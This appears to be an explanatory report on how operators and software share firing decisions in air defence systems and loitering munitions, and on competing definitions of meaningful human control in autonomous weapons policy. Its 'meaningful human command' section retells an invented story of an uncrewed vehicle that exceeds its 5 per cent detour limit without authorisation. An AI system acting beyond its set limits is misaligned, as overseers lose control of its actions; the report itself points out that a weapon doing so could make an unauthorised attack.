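# Human control in air defence systems and loitering munitions: how people and machines share the decision to fire, and what this means for rules on autonomous weapons

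## The two kinds of weapon and how their human control has been studied

Air defence systems and loitering munitions can find and attack a target with little human input, and many armed forces already use them. The Phalanx, an air defence system, is a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. When its crew sets it to automatic mode, its radar and computer detect an incoming missile, check it against pre-set limits and open fire, while an operator watches and can call off the firing. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a drone with a warhead in its body. It flies to an area that its operators chose before launch and circles there, for up to nine hours according to its maker, until a radar on the ground switches on. If the signal matches a frequency band in its memory, it dives on the radar without needing anyone's approval. Its operators do not know at launch which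 radar it will hit.

An operator of the Phalanx air defence system is present when it attacks but has only seconds to act, whereas people may make their last decision about a Harpy loitering munition hours before it attacks. Much of what outsiders know about how people supervise such weapons comes from two reports by the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines air defence systems, and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) examines loitering munitions.

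### What the two weapons are for

An air defence system detects, tracks and destroys aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones in flight to protect a ship, a base, a city or troops in the field. Most use a missile or a gun, and some can also disable a target electronically. Close-in weapon systems such as the Phalanx guard a single ship or base out to about 15 kilometres. Area defence systems such as the American Patriot cover more ground, and a third group intercepts ballistic missiles. At least 89 states operated air defence systems in 2017, according to figures that Bode and Watts cite. A few of these weapons can also fire at surface targets. The Phalanx can engage small boats, and Russia's state arms exporter advertises one version of the AK-630 naval gun for use against troops on the shore.

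Machines took over parts of this work because people no longer had time to do them. As aircraft grew faster between the world wars, gunners had less time to work out where to aim. During the Second World War the US Navy paid for computers that calculated an attacker's distance and path, and its Mark 14 gunsight corrected automatically for the distance an aircraft would cover before the shell arrived. A gunner still had to keep the aircraft in the sight. Radar gave earlier warning, but in the Battle of Britain headquarters staff filtered the reports, plotted them and passed them to the fighter squadrons. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left even less time to respond. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967 with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water, navies became acutely worried that existing defences reacted too slowly. Three naval defence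 systems later entered service: the French Crotale in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the Phalanx in 1980. By 2017 more than twenty states had bought the Phalanx, and its makers had built over 850.

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it. It resembles both a drone and a missile, but a drone such as the American Reaper carries missiles and returns after its mission, and an ordinary homing missile has little time or room to search for a target. Because a loitering munition can search a wide area for a long time, its operators may know what kind of object it will strike without knowing when or where.

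The first loitering munitions date from the 1980s and were designed to suppress enemy air defences by destroying the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, so that friendly aircraft could fly. These radars moved, so a commander could know they were in an area without having a position to aim at. A weapon that waited for them to transmit solved this problem. Israel Aerospace Industries, the maker of the Harpy, later added the Harop, which it showed publicly in 2009. The Harop has a camera and a data link that let an operator pick the target and stop the attack even after it has begun (a "wave-off"). Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have turned to models small enough for a soldier to carry. Dan Gettinger, an analyst of uncrewed aircraft, put the number of states producing loitering munitions at 10 in 2017 and almost 24 by mid-2022.

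### Automation, autonomy and the critical functions

The words "automation" and "autonomy" are often used interchangeably. The roboticist Alan Winfield makes the usual distinction, in which an automated machine runs through a fixed sequence of steps, while an autonomous machine's sensors determine what it does next. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, so autonomy requires neither much intelligence nor machine learning. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 loitering munitions they examined.

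The distinction between automated and autonomous systems is hard to apply to weapons. In their first report, Bode and Watts used the example of an air defence system's command module, the part that processes radar data and manages an engagement. An automated module can carry out the whole targeting process once someone switches it on, but it must follow its programmed order of steps. An autonomous module can carry out the same process and also select among several programmed courses of action according to what its sensors detect. An operator at the console might struggle to tell which kind was running. Two years later, Bode and Watts called a clear-cut distinction "perhaps futile" and wrote of sensor-based systems instead. That is probably the better choice for studying human control, since both kinds of software make the weapon more complex for the person who must supervise it.

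The choice of words also matters politically, because a government that calls its weapon "automated" makes it sound familiar and predictable. British military doctrine, in 2011 and again in 2017, reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Neither the Phalanx nor the Harpy comes close to meeting that definition, so a state using it could own both and truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition limited Britain's part in the international debate, and asked the government to bring it into line with those of other countries.

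One way to avoid this dispute is to ask which tasks the machine performs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, focused on the critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Software in a weapon may also navigate, exchange data or check for faults, and few people object to that. Air defence systems use autonomy almost only for targeting, because people drive the trucks and steer the ships that carry them. A loitering munition also has to fly, so the word "autonomous" in a brochure may refer only to its flight.

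An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many writers put the Harpy in this class, although it is unclear whether any armed force has ever fielded it in an autonomous mode. The Harop falls outside the class as long as an operator picks the target. The Phalanx is harder to classify because in automatic mode it can fire without human intervention, but a person can still intervene. Because changing a weapon's setting may move it into or out of the class, Bode and Watts prefer to speak of autonomous features in weapon systems.

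### Old weapons in a debate about new ones

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that most of these states were still asking what "autonomy" was and how far it should concern them. They were thinking of emerging technology, and the UN's disarmament research institute remarked in 2017 that the discussion had not been about weapons already long in use.

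In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty, explained why such weapons troubled it less, using the Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's system against rockets, as examples. Both work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings and fire at munitions, not people, and a human can override them. They therefore seemed to the Campaign to meet the demand for "meaningful human control", which requires a person's control over an attack to be substantial and not a formality.

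Bode and Watts answer that this kind of description assumes the operator knows enough about what is in the air to make a sound judgement, and understands how the software picks and ranks threats well enough to question the result. Without both, the operator has no good grounds for using an override.

We can only find out whether operators have that knowledge by studying weapons that have already been used, and air defence offers decades of crews, upgrades and accident inquiries to study. A few people saw early on that this history was useful evidence. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch treated the Phalanx and Iron Dome as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons and pointed out that their operators had seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan. John Hawley, a specialist in how people and machines work together, studied the Patriot in depth.

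Loitering munitions are a harder case because the Campaign's reassurances apply poorly to them. An air defence system stays with what it guards, even if that is a moving ship, whereas a loitering munition roams. Many models can attack people, and manufacturers advertise most of the models in the 2023 catalogue for use in towns. Most also come with the promise of a human "in the loop", a person who must act for an attack to happen. Bode and Watts examine how far that promise can be relied on.

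### Datasets and catalogues

Researchers outside the armed forces cannot observe the control room, so they have collected public information. The widest collection is in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the main product of a one-year SIPRI study meant to help diplomats and civil society. Its dataset has 381 entries, including 56 air defence systems as well as loitering munitions and uncrewed air and ground vehicles. According to Bode and Watts, the air defence entries list the developer, country of manufacture, state of development, and past and present users. The entries also record autonomy in targeting under four headings: any critical function, target selection, target engagement, and assistance to targeting.

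Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, built a second, differently designed dataset. She coded 284 weapon systems of the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France) for 18 capabilities, ranging from homing and navigation through target identification, prioritisation and fire control to learning and adaptation. She wanted to study change over time, and coding each capability separately shows which appeared first and how they accumulated. The five countries do not include Israel, the leading maker of loitering munitions. Arizona State University offered the dataset for download but has taken it down, so her coding is hard for others to check.

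Coding several hundred systems in the same format lets a reader count them, compare countries and draw maps. The figure of 89 states comes from the SIPRI study. But every cell needs a definite value, so someone has to decide whether a given missile system "has" autonomy in target selection, even though the makers, ministries and analysts who supply the evidence all use the word differently. In writing about air defence, "autonomous" can even mean that a battery can work without the rest of its network, which has no bearing on who decides to fire.

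Bode and Watts chose to describe weapons in written entries because, they said, the field already had breadth but lacked depth. Their closest models were two surveys by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. *Where to draw the line* (2017) covered 25 weapons, but only two were air defence systems, and it covered those briefly. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) profiled ten weapons, including four loitering munitions. In a written entry, they could report a claim together with the person who made it, and leave contradictions unresolved. They could also follow one weapon through its upgrades, which matters a good deal to an argument that human control shrank by small steps over decades.

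The air defence catalogue of 2021 covers 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defence systems and six against ballistic missiles. Each entry lists the system's users, range, targets and history, and sets out what manufacturers, analysts and journalists have reported about automation in the critical functions. Where they could, Bode and Watts added two numbers as proxies for autonomy: the response time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and how many targets the system can track and engage at once. They reasoned that a shorter response time and more targets leave a person less opportunity to think about each target. That is sensible, but both numbers measure the machine's capabilities, and a crew that keeps its system in manual mode, where the operator authorises each launch, may never work at the advertised speed.

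The loitering munitions catalogue of 2023 covers 24 models from companies in ten states, including eight Israeli and four American models. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. Bode and Watts distinguished three things that brochures tend to conflate: what the software does in an attack, what it does in flight, and the operator's role, including whether the operator can abort an attack (a wave-off). They sorted the models by main target into weapons against radars, armour and people, though these categories are loose because many models take interchangeable warheads. The published table's headings give eight anti-armour and thirteen anti-personnel weapons, but the lists beside them contain nine and twelve.

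Bode and Watts chose the systems in both catalogues deliberately, not at random. For air defence, they included systems that others had called unproblematic, such as the Phalanx, along with types that had shot down airliners. For loitering munitions, they favoured weapons with a combat record but included a few that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow, because abandoned designs show what developers were trying to build. They left out the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine. It flies to coordinates loaded beforehand and, according to analysts, cannot hit a moving target, so some prefer to call it a one-way attack drone. Because of these choices, figures such as the 14 of 24 loitering munitions that can carry a fragmentation warhead do not reliably show the proportion among all loitering munitions. The counts also date from 2021 and 2023, when the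 market was growing fast.

### What open sources leave out

All these collections draw on brochures, press releases, ministry factsheets, news reports and one another. These sources show what a weapon can do, or what its maker says it can do. They seldom show which mode a crew used on a given day, what training the operators had, or what their rules of engagement allowed. Those rules, a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force, change with the situation, and outsiders rarely see them. A weapon may have an automatic mode that its owner forbids or rarely uses. Bode and Watts say they cannot claim to know whether the capabilities they list are used in practice.

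Official British statements about the Phalanx leave unclear how much control a person has over its fire. British doctrine describes it as able to destroy incoming rockets in automatic mode within "very limited parameters". In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence in the House of Lords, named the Phalanx as an exception to the rule that a human acquires every target, but added that a human must still authorise the release of weapons. The two statements can both be true, but neither makes clear whether "authorise" means approving each burst of fire or switching the gun to automatic and standing by, which would give the person much less control.

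Manufacturers also have reasons to be unclear about how autonomous their weapons are. The 2018 House of Lords report recorded a complaint that defence companies "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and then tone both down before bodies such as the United Nations. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, argued in 2022 that the autonomy companies boast of in loitering munitions often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has already identified. An executive of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, described this kind of autonomy in 2020. The operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies there and holds position, which he called "autonomous". Nobody knows how much companies exaggerate or understate autonomy, so the two cannot be assumed to cancel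 out.

Secrecy causes other gaps. Neither ministries nor manufacturers are likely to publish failed tests. Information on Chinese air defence systems is often vague, and Taiwan releases few specifications for its drones. Bode and Watts left out the A-135, a Russian anti-ballistic missile system, because they found almost nothing on its automation, and they ask readers to treat their entries as indicative. The evidence is therefore firmest on how these weapons were designed and weakest on how operators used them. Evidence of use matters most to the claim that practice has lowered the standard of human control.

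To learn more about the operators, Bode and Watts paired each catalogue with case studies: five incidents between 1988 and 2020 in which air defence crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, and the use of loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Records of the shootdowns contain far more about individual operators than any brochure does, but they cover only cases in which something went badly wrong. Almost nothing is public about the many uneventful hours that crews have spent operating the same systems.

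## What human control means: levels, components and rival definitions

Whether a ship's crew controls the fire of its Phalanx anti-missile gun depends on how control is defined, and governments, campaigners and scholars disagree about the definition. One useful test case is a warship on the open sea whose crew has switched the gun to automatic mode. The operator at the console can stop the firing but does not have to do anything for it to start. Few people object to this weapon, even though the operator does very little. Most navies will find a definition that forbids this arrangement too strict, but anyone who proposes a definition that allows it has to explain why so small a role is enough.

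### Five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. He sorted the possible divisions of work between a person and a weapon into five levels, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machinery. They appear in *Staying in the loop* (2016) and again in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a short paper for the diplomats in Geneva:

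1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it with no human involved.

Sharkey judged each level by whether it lets people think slowly. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he distinguished fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, from slow, deliberate reasoning, which they need for a diplomatic decision. Stress or pressure to answer quickly easily disrupts deliberate reasoning, and people then rely on automatic reasoning. They settle on one answer and suppress their doubts. They invent a story to connect scraps of information, for example mistaking muckrakes being loaded onto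 a truck for rifles. They tend to accept what a computer suggests (automation bias). They also overlook evidence that is not in front of them, so they may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy when he is shooting at a wolf near his goats.

On these grounds Sharkey called deliberation about each target the ideal. Choosing from a list could be acceptable if the operator had time to consider the entries, though a ranked list would tempt a busy operator to choose the top entry. He rejected the other three levels. He argued that operators who only have to approve a target come to trust the computer and stop looking for contrary evidence, and that a short time for a veto makes this worse. With a veto, the attack also goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

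The operator of the automatic gun is at level 4, so the gun fails Sharkey's test, and his guidelines make no exception for weapons that fire at missiles. To show the errors that a rushed veto causes, he cites an air defence system, the American Patriot, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. A gun on the open sea may have an easier task, because an object coming at a ship just above the waves at several hundred metres per second needs less interpretation than a man with a rifle or an aircraft in a sky shared with friendly forces.

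Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019), writing for the same committee, kept the levels with slight changes but proposed "if-then" rules for choosing among them. A weapon's mission, where it operates and how it carries out the mission would determine the level of human control the law should require. Under such rules, a veto could be enough for a gun defending a ship on the open sea, while a weapon used in a town could require deliberation about each target.

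The levels also leave out time. Someone with ten minutes to approve one target can think harder than someone with ten seconds to choose from a list, although choosing from a list ranks higher on the scale. Sharkey dealt with this by adding separate conditions. The operator must be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to call the attack off quickly.

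### In the loop or on the loop

Most discussions of these weapons use a looser vocabulary, in which a human is in, on or out of the "loop". The loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model from the American air force officer John Boyd. In the common usage, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) follows, a human is in the loop if the machine can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human who can only supervise and stop the machine is on the loop, and one who has no part in the attack is out of it.

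Writers agree that a person who deliberates about a target is in the loop and that a person with a veto is on the loop. They disagree about cases where a program selects the target and a human must approve it. Common usage puts that human in the loop, because no attack happens without that person's action. Bode and Watts, who added loop labels to Sharkey's levels, put the same human on the loop. They define being in the loop as taking an active part in choosing the specific target as well as in deciding to use force, so they regard an operator who waits for the machine's suggestion and reacts to it as a supervisor.

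The definition matters when a government pledges to keep a human in the loop. A weapon that finds and selects every target itself, and needs one key press each time, would meet that pledge in the common usage but not by Bode and Watts's definition. The term is also ambiguous for a buyer reading a manufacturer's brochure, where "human in the loop" may describe a person who studied a video image for several minutes or one who pressed a key when a symbol turned red.

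Bode and Watts's label draws attention to how passive an approving operator can be, but it hides whether the weapon will fire if the operator does nothing. It will not fire if the operator must approve the launch, but it will if the operator has only a veto. Switching the gun from manual to automatic mode moves the operator from approval to veto, and this may be the most important choice the crew makes. The common label changes from "in the loop" to "on the loop" at that point, while Bode and Watts's stays the same. The common usage is also easier for an outsider to check, because it depends on whether a launch requires someone's action.

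### How many seconds the operator has

Bode and Watts grouped approval with the veto because one can turn into the other when time is short. In an invented example, a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 12 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 40 seconds. The computer needs 6 seconds to confirm the track, classify the object and work out where to aim. The gun must open fire before the missile is within 3 kilometres, which is 10 seconds from impact, because it needs time to score a hit and because the wreckage of a missile destroyed too close could still strike the ship. That leaves the operator 40 − 6 − 10 = 24 seconds.

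The general formula is:

operator's time = (detection distance − last firing distance) ÷ speed − processing time

Doubling the missile's speed to 600 metres per second cuts the operator's time by more than half, to 9 seconds, because the computer still takes 6. At 900 metres per second, the operator has 4 seconds. If the 600-metre-per-second missile flies so low that the radar detects it only at 6 kilometres, the gun would open fire a second late even with no human involved. If four of the 300-metre-per-second missiles arrive together and the operator considers them one at a time, each gets 6 seconds, including the time to notice the alert, read the display and reach for the key.

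An operator with 24 seconds might check the object's height and course, see whether it answers a radio identification signal, or ask a colleague about friendly aircraft, but 4 seconds is too short for any of these checks. The crew also knows that hesitating could lose the ship, so it has good reason to approve whatever the computer marks as a missile unless something is plainly wrong. The operator must still press the key, but the only real decision left is whether to refuse. Bode and Watts describe this as approval becoming a de facto veto with a time limit.

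How much choice an operator has when approving an attack can depend on the target. In the same mode and at the same console, an operator may have a real choice about a slow aircraft at long range and almost none about a fast missile at short range. We therefore learn little about an operator's control from knowing that a weapon "requires human approval", unless we also know what targets it is likely to face.

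### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, responded the next month with *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that, according to British military doctrine, letting an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" from existing practice and could be legal. A human always sets some limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control in that minimal sense would not rule out any weapon. Article 36 called instead for "meaningful human control" over each attack.

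It named three requirements. People who plan or carry out an attack need information about the target area, the reason a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aim and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Roff, who built the dataset of 284 weapon systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in a briefing for CCW delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the attack.

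Pressing the button is not enough to give a person control over a weapon. If the operator sees only the computer's prompt and presses the button whenever it appears, the weapon hits the same targets it would have hit without an operator. The operator may take the blame for a mistake but cannot prevent it. To make a difference, a person must either know something the computer does not or judge the same information differently, and must be able to act in time.

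Roff and Moyes listed four elements that increase control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings. People should act in time, and timely intervention should be possible. Someone should be accountable. Where a system works faster than people can, they accepted that another system or process might intervene instead. For the gun, this would let an automatic safety check do part of an operator's work.

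They also left open how much of each element is enough. To them, the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that states still had to work this out. They asked negotiators, among other things, how far current practice should shape expectations, given that armed forces already accept limits on human control. Bode and Watts's later work on air defence is largely an attempt to answer that question.

Whether a human controls the automatic gun depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes wanted human control at the tactical level, over each attack, because the laws of war place duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In their view, a weapon should not go from one attack to another without a human order. But they acknowledged that the law does not define in practical terms where an attack begins and ends, and that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects.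 If four missiles approach within a minute and the captain switches the gun to automatic to meet them, the captain has arguably decided on that attack. If the gun instead stays in automatic mode for a six-hour watch and fires twice, at objects nobody knew about when the watch began, it is much harder to say that anyone decided on the second attack, and the only human control over it is the veto.

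Article 36 noted the usual argument that ship-mounted guns are lawful because operators understand how the sensor works and control where and for how long it runs. It neither exempted nor condemned these guns, but it criticised British doctrine for giving no guidance on how tight the limits on place and time had to be.

### Three components and three prerequisites

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, turns the demand for control into practical measures. It identifies the basic problem as the user not choosing the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike, because something in the surroundings triggers the weapon. Three kinds of measure can reduce the resulting uncertainty. Technical limits restrict the types of target and the weapon's effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms. Limits on the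 conditions of use keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians away from it. Human-machine interaction lets people supervise the weapon and intervene.

Bode and Watts found the same three components in a set of treaty proposals by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but they sorted some measures differently from the SIPRI and ICRC study. That study counted a time limit among the weapon's settings, while Bode and Watts put it among the conditions of use. Both groups wanted all three components, and neither said which mattered most.

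The gun at sea does well on the first two. It fires at short range and only at objects that meet narrow criteria, and civilians are seldom near a warship on the open ocean. It does badly on human-machine interaction. It is therefore under meaningful human control only if strong limits can make up for weak supervision.

Bode and Watts regard human-machine interaction as the decisive component because it operates at the moment of attack, while much of the work on the other components is done during design and planning. There is a good argument for this, since designers and planners can set limits only for situations they foresee. If a friendly aircraft meets the system's criteria for a missile, the operator is the last safeguard. But an operator with 4 seconds to decide is a poor safeguard, and narrower criteria might protect that aircraft better than a more alert crew would. Their view is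 most convincing where the operator has time to use what they know.

For that component, Bode and Watts set out three prerequisites:

- Functional understanding: the operator knows how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, for example in classifying radar tracks.
- Situational understanding: the operator grasps what is in the area, what it means and what will happen next.
- Capacity to scrutinise: the operator can question the machine's choice of target and does not simply trust it.

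Operators should also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want international law to treat the prerequisites as hard limits on what states may develop.

The gun's operator can gain functional understanding in training. Situational understanding depends on what the operator learned before the alarm from the ship's other sensors and the rest of the crew. Scrutiny takes time after the alarm. In the invented example, the operator perhaps has enough time against the slow missile but too little against the fast one. A state that applied the prerequisites strictly would have to forbid automatic mode against the fastest missiles, where that mode is most useful. Any government asked to accept these limits is likely to raise this objection.

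### Judgment, shared control and command

Other writers and governments prefer different terms. Boulanin and colleagues saw the same concern behind all of them, that humans must exert some control over force in specific attacks, and found that people disagree mainly about how and when they should do so. That disagreement is large in the case of the gun.

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from a Pentagon directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*. The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. American officials consider the word "control" misleading and too restrictive, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. They may also have political reasons for avoiding it, because "meaningful human control" came from people who wanted a ban, as a primer from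 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) noted.

In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the US government said it had chosen the wording to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. The paper also described a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger is over. The pilot briefly has less control, but the machine does what the pilot would want.

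The American phrase suits the automatic gun. A captain who switches it on has judged that missiles may be coming, that no friendly aircraft is near and that the crew could not react fast enough by hand. The word "appropriate" also allows a stricter standard near a busy air route than in an empty ocean. But the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to say which arrangements would fall short, and the government that operates the weapon is likely to decide.

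Senior officials exercise part of the judgment that the directive requires long before any attack, because they must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting whose work Bode and Watts cite, makes this spread of decisions central to her account of control. Firing comes at the end of a long process in which other people have set objectives, gathered intelligence, chosen weapons and estimated the harm to civilians. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates from a planning staff may know little about the building below, yet few would say that nobody controlled the attack.

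On this view, the gun's operator is one of many people who control its fire, along with the engineers who set its target criteria, the officers who wrote its rules of engagement and the captain who chose where and in which mode to use it. This describes how armed forces work more realistically than an account of the operator's console alone. Its weakness is that the engineers and officers made decisions about missiles in general, so only someone on the ship can intervene if a friendly pilot radios for help twenty seconds before the gun fires.

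Roff and Moyes accept that control also depends on what people do before and after an attack, but they deny that a higher-level commander can make up for missing control at the tactical level. They argue that the more broadly people define an "attack", the less the responsible commander knows about where and when force will be used. Ekelhof's account is persuasive as a description, but it does not show that earlier decisions can replace later ones.

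"Meaningful human command" is a more recent alternative. In *Meaningful human command* (2023), Devitt proposed directives modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. A commander would set out beforehand what an autonomous system may do in different circumstances, and would remain responsible without having to intervene constantly. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues based the phrase on "mission command", the practice in many Western forces of telling subordinates the purpose, limits and desired result, and leaving the method to them.

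Hepworth and colleagues object that control wastes the speed for which armed forces buy autonomous machines, that it often depends on a data link an enemy can jam, and that it makes little sense to buy autonomy and then restrict it. The objection about data links is serious for weapons that fly far from their operators, but not for a gun mounted on the operators' own ship. All three objections apply mainly to constant, detailed supervision, whereas Roff and Moyes asked only for timely action and a chance to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues also write that control need not mean steering the machine remotely.

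They illustrate command with an invented story about an uncrewed vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle goes ahead even though its message does not get through. The commander approves the detour while it is under way. In the story, the vehicle's decision is sensible and saves the patient time. A weapon that exceeded its limits in the same way could carry out an attack that nobody had authorised, and later approval would not undo the attack.

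The automatic gun shows how different existing air defence is from command. The gun only compares sensor readings with set limits and does not interpret a commander's intent. One could call the captain's order to switch it on an act of command, but that would not show whether the limits were good or whether the operator could correct a mistake.

### Doubts that control is possible or enough

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts the assumption behind all these proposals, that a suitable arrangement can give people real authority over the weapon. She argues that people who work through a machine that processes more information than they can, and faster, come to see the situation as the machine presents it and lose the independent judgement that control requires. If she is right, better displays and longer training will not solve the problem. Her argument seems strongest for software that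 sifts large amounts of data about people, since the operator has little else to go on. The gun's operator has a simpler problem, lack of time, which eases when the threat is slower or farther away.

Bode and Watts quote Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, as saying that meaningful control requires humans "to deliberate about a target before initiating any and every attack". Few automated weapons could meet this standard. The gun in automatic mode does not, because nobody deliberates about the particular object before the gun fires.

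Suchman has also questioned the data and categories that military systems use to identify targets. If a category is wrong, a careful operator who applies it will still attack the wrong target, so control at the console is not enough. This worry is greater for "fighter" than for "object approaching the ship at 600 metres per second", which a radar can measure. Suchman still supports rules. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), which she wrote with Sharkey and others, proposed a framework for ensuring meaningful human control.

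### The British definition

For years the United Kingdom avoided much of this argument through its definition of autonomy. Its doctrine required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent", though human oversight "may still be present". Autonomy depended on how much the machine understood, not how much work it left to the operator, so the automatic gun would not have become autonomous if the operator had left the console. The government had separately promised human control of all weapons but, as Article 36 complained in 2013, did not say what that involved.

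In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 objected that the British wording defined autonomous weapons as something technologically infeasible for the foreseeable future. Watts, in written evidence to a House of Lords committee, likewise criticised the definition's very high and possibly unattainable threshold. Christian Enemark, in his evidence to the committee, compared the British definition with the broader one that the ICRC adopted in 2021, which covers some existing weapons. The British definition seemed to cover only systems under the overall control of some highly sophisticated future AI. He presumed that the Ministry of Defence had such systems in mind when it gave assurances that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

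The old definition was a poor basis for a debate about human control, because a simple machine can leave its operator with as little to do as a sophisticated one. It did capture a real technical difference between software that could work towards a general goal and software that follows set limits.

The ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine publication that contained the definition. In an annex on autonomous weapons to its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, it called it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Article 36, in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, welcomed the change but found the position short on detail. A supervised gun on the open sea would probably pass the new test, but the phrase "context-appropriate" does not settle whether it would still pass with nobody at the console,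 or with an operator who had only 4 seconds to stop it.

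## How air defence systems divide the work between operator and machine

How long an operator has to stop an air defence system, and what they can learn in that time, depends on how much of the work the software has already done. According to Bode and Watts, most systems have four parts: radars, a command module, launchers, and the missiles or shells. People work mainly in the command module. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) cites descriptions of the American Patriot, whose only crew is three people in a single cabin, and of the Italian Spada 2000, whose operations centre needs two. These operators see symbols and figures that software has produced from radar echoes, and rarely see the aircraft or missile itself.

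### An engagement in manual mode

A hypothetical missile battery guards an airfield. Its crew has set it to manual mode, and an unexpected aircraft appears 60 kilometres away.

In the first step, detection, the search radar receives echoes from everything in its beam, including hills, rain and birds, and software filters out most of these echoes before it puts symbols on the display. Operators may be able to adjust the filter, but they cannot check the objects it removes.

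Next, the software links successive echoes into a track and calculates the object's height, speed and course. Computers have done this since the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network combined reports from radars around the country and showed its operators which defences could reach each aircraft. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) says that SAGE's operators at first ordered each interception themselves, and that the network could later send updates straight to the units that would fire. The airfield's crew sees the track as a symbol with a few figures beside it. They can compare it with data from another radar, but they can't practically redo the calculation.

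Identification is harder, because a radar echo shows where something is but not whose it is. The software compares the track with engagement zones, which planners draw up from the routes of airliners and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also send a coded radio signal, to which a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically ("identification, friend or foe", or IFF). A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with broken equipment. The Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system, makes the friend-or-foe check automatically, but according to accounts that Watts and Bode cite, it takes an operator's "expertise and experience" to tell whether an unidentified aircraft is civilian or military.

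A person can probably contribute most at this step. The operator can ask headquarters about flight plans, have someone call the aircraft by radio, or wait to see whether it turns away. Most of these checks depend on a wider network of radars and command posts. Each launcher of Sweden's BAMSE system can reportedly fight without outside information or a link to higher command. That keeps the battery working if an enemy cuts its communications, but the crew then has fewer ways to identify an unknown track.

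The crew must then judge whether the object is a threat. The software estimates where it is heading and when it will arrive, and the operators compare this with their rules of engagement. If several threats approach together, the command module also ranks them. In Bode and Watts's outline of an engagement, operators take part in assessing targets and launching, but the software does the ranking, using criteria that people programmed earlier. The Spada 2000 also assigns launchers to the targets at the top of its list. An operator in manual mode can choose a different target, but needs time to find a reason to do so.

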